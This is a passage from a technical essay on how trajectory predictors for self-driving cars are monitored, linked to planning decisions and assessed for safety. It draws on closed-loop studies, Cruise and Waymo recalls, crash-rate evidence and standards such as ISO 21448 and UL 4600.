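where miss_t is 1 if the true position was outside the region and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and enlarges the next region, while a hit raises it by 0.005. One miss therefore balances nine hits. Over a long drive, the average miss rate approaches 10 percent even if conditions change, provided the regions can become as large as necessary. But the regions grow only after misses have occurred, and the guarantee does not apply to any particular junction.

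Change detectors can complement conformal prediction regions. Guo and Su (2026) rely on the predictor's own uncertainty estimates for calibration in familiar conditions and use a change detector to trigger a fallback when conditions change. A vehicle could likewise use its normal conformal radius until CUSUM raises an alarm, then switch to a larger one. Developers would still need evidence that the larger radius is sufficient.

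### Limits of monitoring

A monitor can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. A density method relies on an encoder trained on familiar scenes, which may give an unfamiliar junction almost the same numbers as a familiar one. The router in Adaptive Prediction Ensemble is also a trained network and, like GNeVA's posterior network, can be confident and wrong on unfamiliar input. Error monitors depend less on training, but they need accurate tracks. If the perception software loses a car behind a lorry, the monitor has no error to add to its sum.

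Error monitoring is also slow. The final error of a three-second forecast is known only three seconds later, when an ego vehicle moving at ten metres per second has travelled 30 metres. A CUSUM delay of eight steps at ten steps per second adds 0.8 seconds. Scoring only the first second of each forecast gives faster feedback, but early errors are small and may not show that the predictor has chosen the wrong exit. Error monitoring is therefore better at recognising that a whole district is unfamiliar than at preventing the first bad decision there. To prevent that decision, the vehicle needs an immediate signal, such as disagreement or the gradient score, even though these are less reliable.

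When unfamiliar scenes are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of familiar scenes. In 100,000 scenes it would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. A vehicle that braked hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

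The vehicle's response to an alarm has to match the strength of the evidence and the vehicle's position. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats detection as only one part of monitoring, because the system must also adapt safely to what it detects. Before an unprotected left turn, the ego vehicle can respond to even a weak alarm by waiting a few seconds for a larger gap. Once it is crossing the oncoming lane, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing. Both of Guo and Su's papers leave the link between detection and the planner's response to future work, so the detection delays they report, measured in time steps, do not show whether an alarm would come early enough to avoid a crash. A closed-loop test could measure this by running the same drives with and without the monitor and counting the collisions it prevents and those its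 false alarms cause.

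## Judging what prediction errors mean for safety

Whether a wrong forecast causes a crash depends on what the planner does with it. Some large errors have no effect because the ego vehicle would have waited anyway, but a small error in a predicted probability can lead the planner to steer the vehicle into the path of an oncoming car.

### From a probability to a decision

At the unprotected left turn, the planner can turn now or wait for the oncoming car to pass. Suppose it compares the expected costs of the two, measured in seconds of delay. Waiting costs 5 seconds. The planner counts a collision as 10,000 seconds, and one in ten turns in front of a car going straight ends in a collision, because in the other nine somebody brakes in time. If p is the predicted probability that the car goes straight, then

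expected cost of turning now = p × 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 × p.

Turning now is the cheaper option only if p is below 0.5 percent.

| Predicted chance that the car goes straight | Expected cost of turning now | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | Wait |
| 5% | 50 | Wait |
| 0.2% | 2 | Turn |

If the true probability is 40 percent, a forecast of 5 percent is badly wrong but harmless here, because the vehicle still doesn't turn. A forecast of 0.2 percent makes the vehicle turn, at a true expected loss of 400. The two forecasts differ by less than five percentage points, and minADE and minFDE give both the same score.

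Checking such a small probability takes a lot of data. An assessor could collect n independent cases in which the predictor gave going straight a probability below 0.5 percent. If no car went straight in any of them, the true share that go straight is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the share is below 0.5 percent therefore takes about 600 such cases, recorded in the kind of place where the vehicle will drive.

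Many planners skip this calculation. They treat the most probable path as certain and correct the plan a fraction of a second later if that path proves wrong. Such a planner turns whenever a right turn is the most probable forecast, whether the chance of going straight is 5 percent or 40 percent.

A contingency planner prepares a separate plan for each mode but gives all the plans the same start. At the junction, the ego vehicle might creep forward at two metres per second for one second. If the paths cross three metres ahead, it then has one metre left, and braking at four metres per second squared would stop it in half a metre. By then the oncoming car may have begun to turn, and the ego vehicle can still either complete its own turn or stop, so the planner has allowed for the 5 percent case without giving up the turn.

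### When the vehicle freezes

Forecasts can also be too spread out. Suppose the oncoming car will go straight and should reach the crossing point in four seconds, while the ego vehicle needs three seconds to clear it. The planner allows the turn only if the chance that the car arrives first is at most 1 percent. If the predicted arrival time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, the chance is 0.04 percent and the ego vehicle turns. With a standard deviation of one second, the chance is 16 percent and it waits.

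With the second forecast, the vehicle could turn only if the car were at least 5.3 seconds away, compared with 3.7 seconds for the first. On a road where cars are four seconds apart, a vehicle using the second forecast would never turn. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. Crowds make it worse, because ten road users who each have a 0.2 percent chance of getting in the way add up to a risk of about 2 percent.

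A predictor that widens its forecasts in unfamiliar scenes, as GNeVA was meant to, can therefore make the vehicle safer or merely stop it at every busy junction. Stopping has its own dangers. Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, recalled its software in 2024 over unexpected braking. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* gives the safety risk as a rear-end collision with a road user following closely. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, is the American regulator of vehicle safety.)

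### Open-loop accuracy is a weak guide to driving

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested how well prediction accuracy tracks driving performance. They trained predictors on recordings from SUMMIT, a simulator of dense urban traffic, then ran driving tests in it with eight of them, pairing each with two planners. RVO simply picks a collision-free speed for the next moment, while DESPOT accounts for uncertainty and other road users' reactions. The driving score combined safety (how often the vehicle came within a metre of someone), speed and smoothness.

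The average error on recorded data had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the DESPOT planner, predictors with larger errors even tended to result in better driving, though the researchers dismiss this as chance. The average error measured during the simulated drives was a much better guide to the driving score.

Tran and colleagues call the difference between the two settings the dynamics gap. In a recording, the oncoming driver reacts to what the recording vehicle did. In a live drive, if the predictor forecasts a right turn, the ego vehicle creeps forward. The oncoming driver sees this and slows down, so the forecast has changed the situation the predictor must forecast next.

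According to the paper, the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0 percent of the mismatch between accuracy and driving with RVO and 70.3 percent with DESPOT. For RVO, the same analysis attributes 0.70 to multi-modal prediction and 0.77 to the dynamics gap, out of a total of 1.00, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. The correlation between error and driving performance also appears to have reached only about −0.5 with DESPOT, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with better driving. With eight predictors, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The case against open-loop scores is therefore more convincing than the case for this replacement.

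Computation speed also affected driving scores. The table shows the scores with DESPOT when the simulator ran in real time and when it ran more slowly, which gave the predictor and planner more time to compute.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Real time | 10 times slower | About 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
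| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| HiVT (a transformer) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |

In real time, driving was best by a wide margin with the constant-velocity predictor, because DESPOT calls the predictor many times while it searches for a plan, which puts slower predictors at a disadvantage. Slow prediction would do much less harm in a planner that needs one forecast per step. The two map-based networks still did worse than constant velocity when given 30 times as much computing time, but this may reflect the simulated traffic more than the behaviour of real drivers. If simulated drivers mostly hold their speed, a complex predictor can improve little on constant velocity.

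### Does a better planner make up for a worse predictor?

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, repeated the comparison with newer predictors and real recordings. The predictors included MTR-Mini, a version of MTR with 86 percent fewer parameters. They trained the predictors on four datasets and tested them on a fifth, nuPlan, choosing 50 scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user would have reached the same point at nearly the same time. One planner used only each road user's most probable path, and the other was a contingency planner. Each scene was scored from 0 to 1, with a score of 0 if the ego vehicle was at fault in a collision.

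| Predictor | Average error in the drives, best of six | At-fault collisions, single-path planner | At-fault collisions, contingency planner | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 12% | 2% | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% | 0.697 | 0.850 |
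| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 14% | 8% | 0.585 | 0.790 |

With the single-path planner, the vehicle caused a collision in six of the 50 scenes even when it was given everyone's exact future path. Switching to the contingency planner raised MTR's score by 0.12, twice the difference between the best and worst neural predictors in the table with that planner. The switch also made the vehicle slightly slower and its ride less smooth. A developer with a fairly good predictor may therefore gain more from improving the planner than from reducing prediction error by another ten centimetres.

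Forecasts still need to be reasonably accurate, even with the contingency planner. Simple kinematic predictors, which ignore the map and the traffic, scored only 0.748 with it, and Bouzidi and colleagues found that driving with it stayed robust up to an average error of about 1.3 metres.

MTR-Mini's collision rate of 2 percent is one collision and MTR's 8 percent is four, so the difference could easily be chance and is too weak to show that smaller networks drive better. The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did, so the test leaves out the reactions that cause Tran and colleagues' dynamics gap.

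The studies disagree about the importance of temporal consistency, meaning how little a forecast changes from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues found that it mattered for the single-path planner, which kept changing its plan when the most probable mode changed. Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation with driving performance. The studies used different planners, and much of the weak correlation in the newer one comes from two versions of AutoBot that had both erratic forecasts and poor driving results. A developer need not settle the general question, because consistency is easy to measure with the planner that the vehicle will use.

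### Three recalls over wrong predictions

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its automated driving software files a recall report with NHTSA. The vehicles usually stay in service and receive new software. In three cases, the company itself cited a wrong prediction.

The first case resembles the left-turn example. On 3 June 2022, a Cruise vehicle was turning left across a junction in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which Cruise submitted, an oncoming car was travelling at about 40 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise vehicle's path, and braked hard. The car instead left the lane, went straight on and struck the right rear of the Cruise vehicle. Shepardson (2022) reports two injuries.

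Cruise disabled unprotected left turns and reduced its operating area while it investigated. A software update on 6 July improved the vehicles' predictions, and the company later filed the recall for 80 vehicles. Cruise determined that the updated software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. This is useful, but it covers only one event, which the engineers already knew about.

According to the report, this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. One event is too few to estimate the true rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere between about one in 22,000 and one in five million.

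Predicting an explicit goal might have made this case worse. A predictor that follows lane connections finds only one exit from a right-turn lane, so it would need something like GoalNet's free path to include going straight. Checking whether the car could physically make the turn looks more promising. For a turn with a 12-metre radius and good grip, the bent-road test gives a maximum speed of about 20 miles per hour. A car travelling at 40 has to start braking at least 17 metres before the turn. If it hasn't done so by then, the predictor can rule the turn out. The recall report does not say how far away the car was, so it is unclear whether this check would have helped in time. A monitor might have flagged such a fast car in a turning lane, but the Cruise vehicle was already in the junction, where stopping was part of the problem.

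In March 2023, a Cruise vehicle drove into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about ten miles per hour. Cruise said its software had based the forecast on the front section of the bus, which it could no longer see, instead of the rear section slowing ahead of it. The company updated the software within days and recalled 300 vehicles. Knowing the bus's goal would not have helped, since the bus stayed in its lane and the software misjudged when its rear would stop. A monitor that compared the last half second of forecasts with the motion of the visible rear section could have found the mismatch, perhaps early enough for the car to brake harder.

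In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A vehicle from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit the pickup, and a second Waymo vehicle hit it a few minutes later. Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the two trucks faced different directions. It updated the software and, in February 2024, recalled 444 vehicles.

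Lane-based goals might have helped here if the predictor had given less weight to the direction the pickup was facing. A kinematic model could have done harm, because it assumes that a vehicle moves where its wheels point. The pickup kept moving in an unexpected direction, so forecasts of its motion would have been wrong repeatedly, and a cumulative sum can detect such repeated errors. Even if the first vehicle had reacted too late, an alarm shared across the fleet could have warned the second.

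### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo's recalls of 2026 also involve unfamiliar scenes, but the company gives different causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that can drive on freeways without a human driver. In six events in Phoenix in April, vehicles passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane.

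The report attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Those are failures of perception and planning, and the report does not mention motion prediction. The remedy improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the vehicles slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

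The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three days earlier, Waymo had changed its operating area to reduce exposure to freeway closures, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV also cited an incident in which a Waymo vehicle tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problems. Waymo then suspended driverless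 freeway service in its other markets.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, which Rivers says appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall for closed freeway lanes still had no final remedy at the end of the month. The other recall covers intersections where a person directs traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says this second recall followed a collision in which a vehicle obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

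Passing the police cars may have involved a wrong prediction of what they would do, but these accounts don't establish that. In Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, blames Waymo's move to end-to-end learning for its trouble with details such as a gap between two cones. If he is right, it may become hard to attribute such failures to prediction, perception or planning.

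For an assessor, the repeated failure after the June remedy is the most useful part of this history. A fix that handles the recorded incidents may not handle a different arrangement of cones. Similarly, according to the Straits Times report, NHTSA is examining whether a 2025 update failed to stop Waymo vehicles from passing school buses with flashing red lights, and most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy. An assessor should ask for tests on variations the engineers did not use to develop the fix.

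### What crash rates add

These incidents have to be weighed against a good overall record. Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). A year earlier it claimed 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). All three figures come from the company and depend on which human drivers and roads it uses for comparison.

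Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) gives some outside support for the direction of the trend. The newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Crashes involving its vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the rate can still fall if mileage grows faster than crashes. For example, if mileage quadruples while crashes triple, the rate falls by a quarter.

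If the company's figures are roughly right, replacing human drivers with Waymo vehicles on the same roads prevents many injuries, and a recall does not change that. But crash rates can't be used to judge whether the vehicles are ready for new conditions. The 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes do not raise Waymo's crash rate, because it reported no collisions or injuries in them, even though workers may have been metres away. Crash rates on city streets are also weak evidence of safety on freeways, where a vehicle needs much more distance to stop.

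Measuring the rate of rare outcomes takes an enormous number of miles. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95 percent confidence that its own rate was lower. The developer will have changed the software repeatedly during that time, and after each change it is unclear how many of the earlier miles still count. A crash rate also reflects the whole vehicle, so one with a poor predictor and a cautious planner may have an excellent record until it moves to a city where caution no longer makes up for the prediction errors.

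### What the standards ask for

The main standards require the developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but none sets a maximum prediction error. They differ in what the argument has to cover.

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a predictor may mistake a vehicle's slowing at a raised crossing for the start of a turn, even though the software is working exactly as trained. The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and not hazardous. The developer must make known hazardous scenarios safe enough, then search for unknown ones through testing and road experience until there is good reason to think that few remain. Because nobody can list the unknown scenarios, that judgement rests on evidence about how often new ones still turn up.

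ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must set safety requirements specific to the component, control how they collect and check its data, argue that the trained model meets the requirements, and monitor it after release. Developers of a motion predictor therefore have to justify their choice of training cities in writing, as a safety decision.

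UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. It lists many things the argument should cover, including gaps in training data and surprises in operation. The developer must also define indicators that show whether the argument's assumptions still hold once vehicles are on the road. The error of the one-second forecast in each district would be a sensible indicator.

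UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping and uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. An authority audits the manufacturer's safety processes and tests the vehicle. The UN's wider approach to automated driving combines such audits with a safety case, track and road tests, and reporting from vehicles in service. This approach applies to the whole driving system, so developers have to work out what it implies for the predictor.

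### Evidence to request for a predictor

An assessor can learn very little about the risk from a leaderboard score alone. The table lists more useful evidence and what a goal-based or variational design contributes to each item.

| Evidence to request | From goals | From variational structure |
|---|---|---|
| Error in each new city, compared with a locally trained model | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
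| Distance from real end points to the nearest candidate goal | A direct measure of missing options | Nothing |
| How often each exit occurs when the model gives it a small probability | A probability for each exit | A full distribution to check |
| Large errors that changed the planner's decision, with their causes | A readable record of expected destinations | Sampled alternatives |
| Closed-loop drives with the real planner, reactive traffic and realistic computing time | Nothing | Nothing |
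| Towed, articulated and rule-breaking vehicles | Helpful only if the right goal is a candidate | Helpful only if training covered similar motion |
| Faithfulness checks on the explanations | Shows what the model expects, but not why | Labels that still need testing |
| The monitor's delay, false alarms and effect on collisions | A warning if vehicles keep missing every goal | An uncertainty signal that may fail in new places |
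| Repeat tests after every software update | Nothing | Nothing |

Predicted goals contribute more than variational structure, mostly because people can check them against a map and what drivers later did. A variational model can supply a richer distribution, but the developer still has to show that its probabilities match how often those outcomes occur in the new city.

The closed-loop drives deserve the most attention because they are the only item that links forecasts to collisions. The assessor should ask for the same drives to be repeated with the current neural network, a perfect forecast and a constant-velocity forecast. If the vehicle still crashes with a perfect forecast, the developer should look at the planner first. If the constant-velocity forecast does as well as the network, either the scenes are too easy or the planner is not using the information the network provides.

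The assessor also needs to know how the vehicle will drive where there is too little evidence. A developer may have only 50 recordings of left turns at raised crossings, not the 600 needed in the earlier example. The vehicle can still drive in that city if it waits for a larger gap at those junctions, or takes another route, while the developer collects the remaining recordings.
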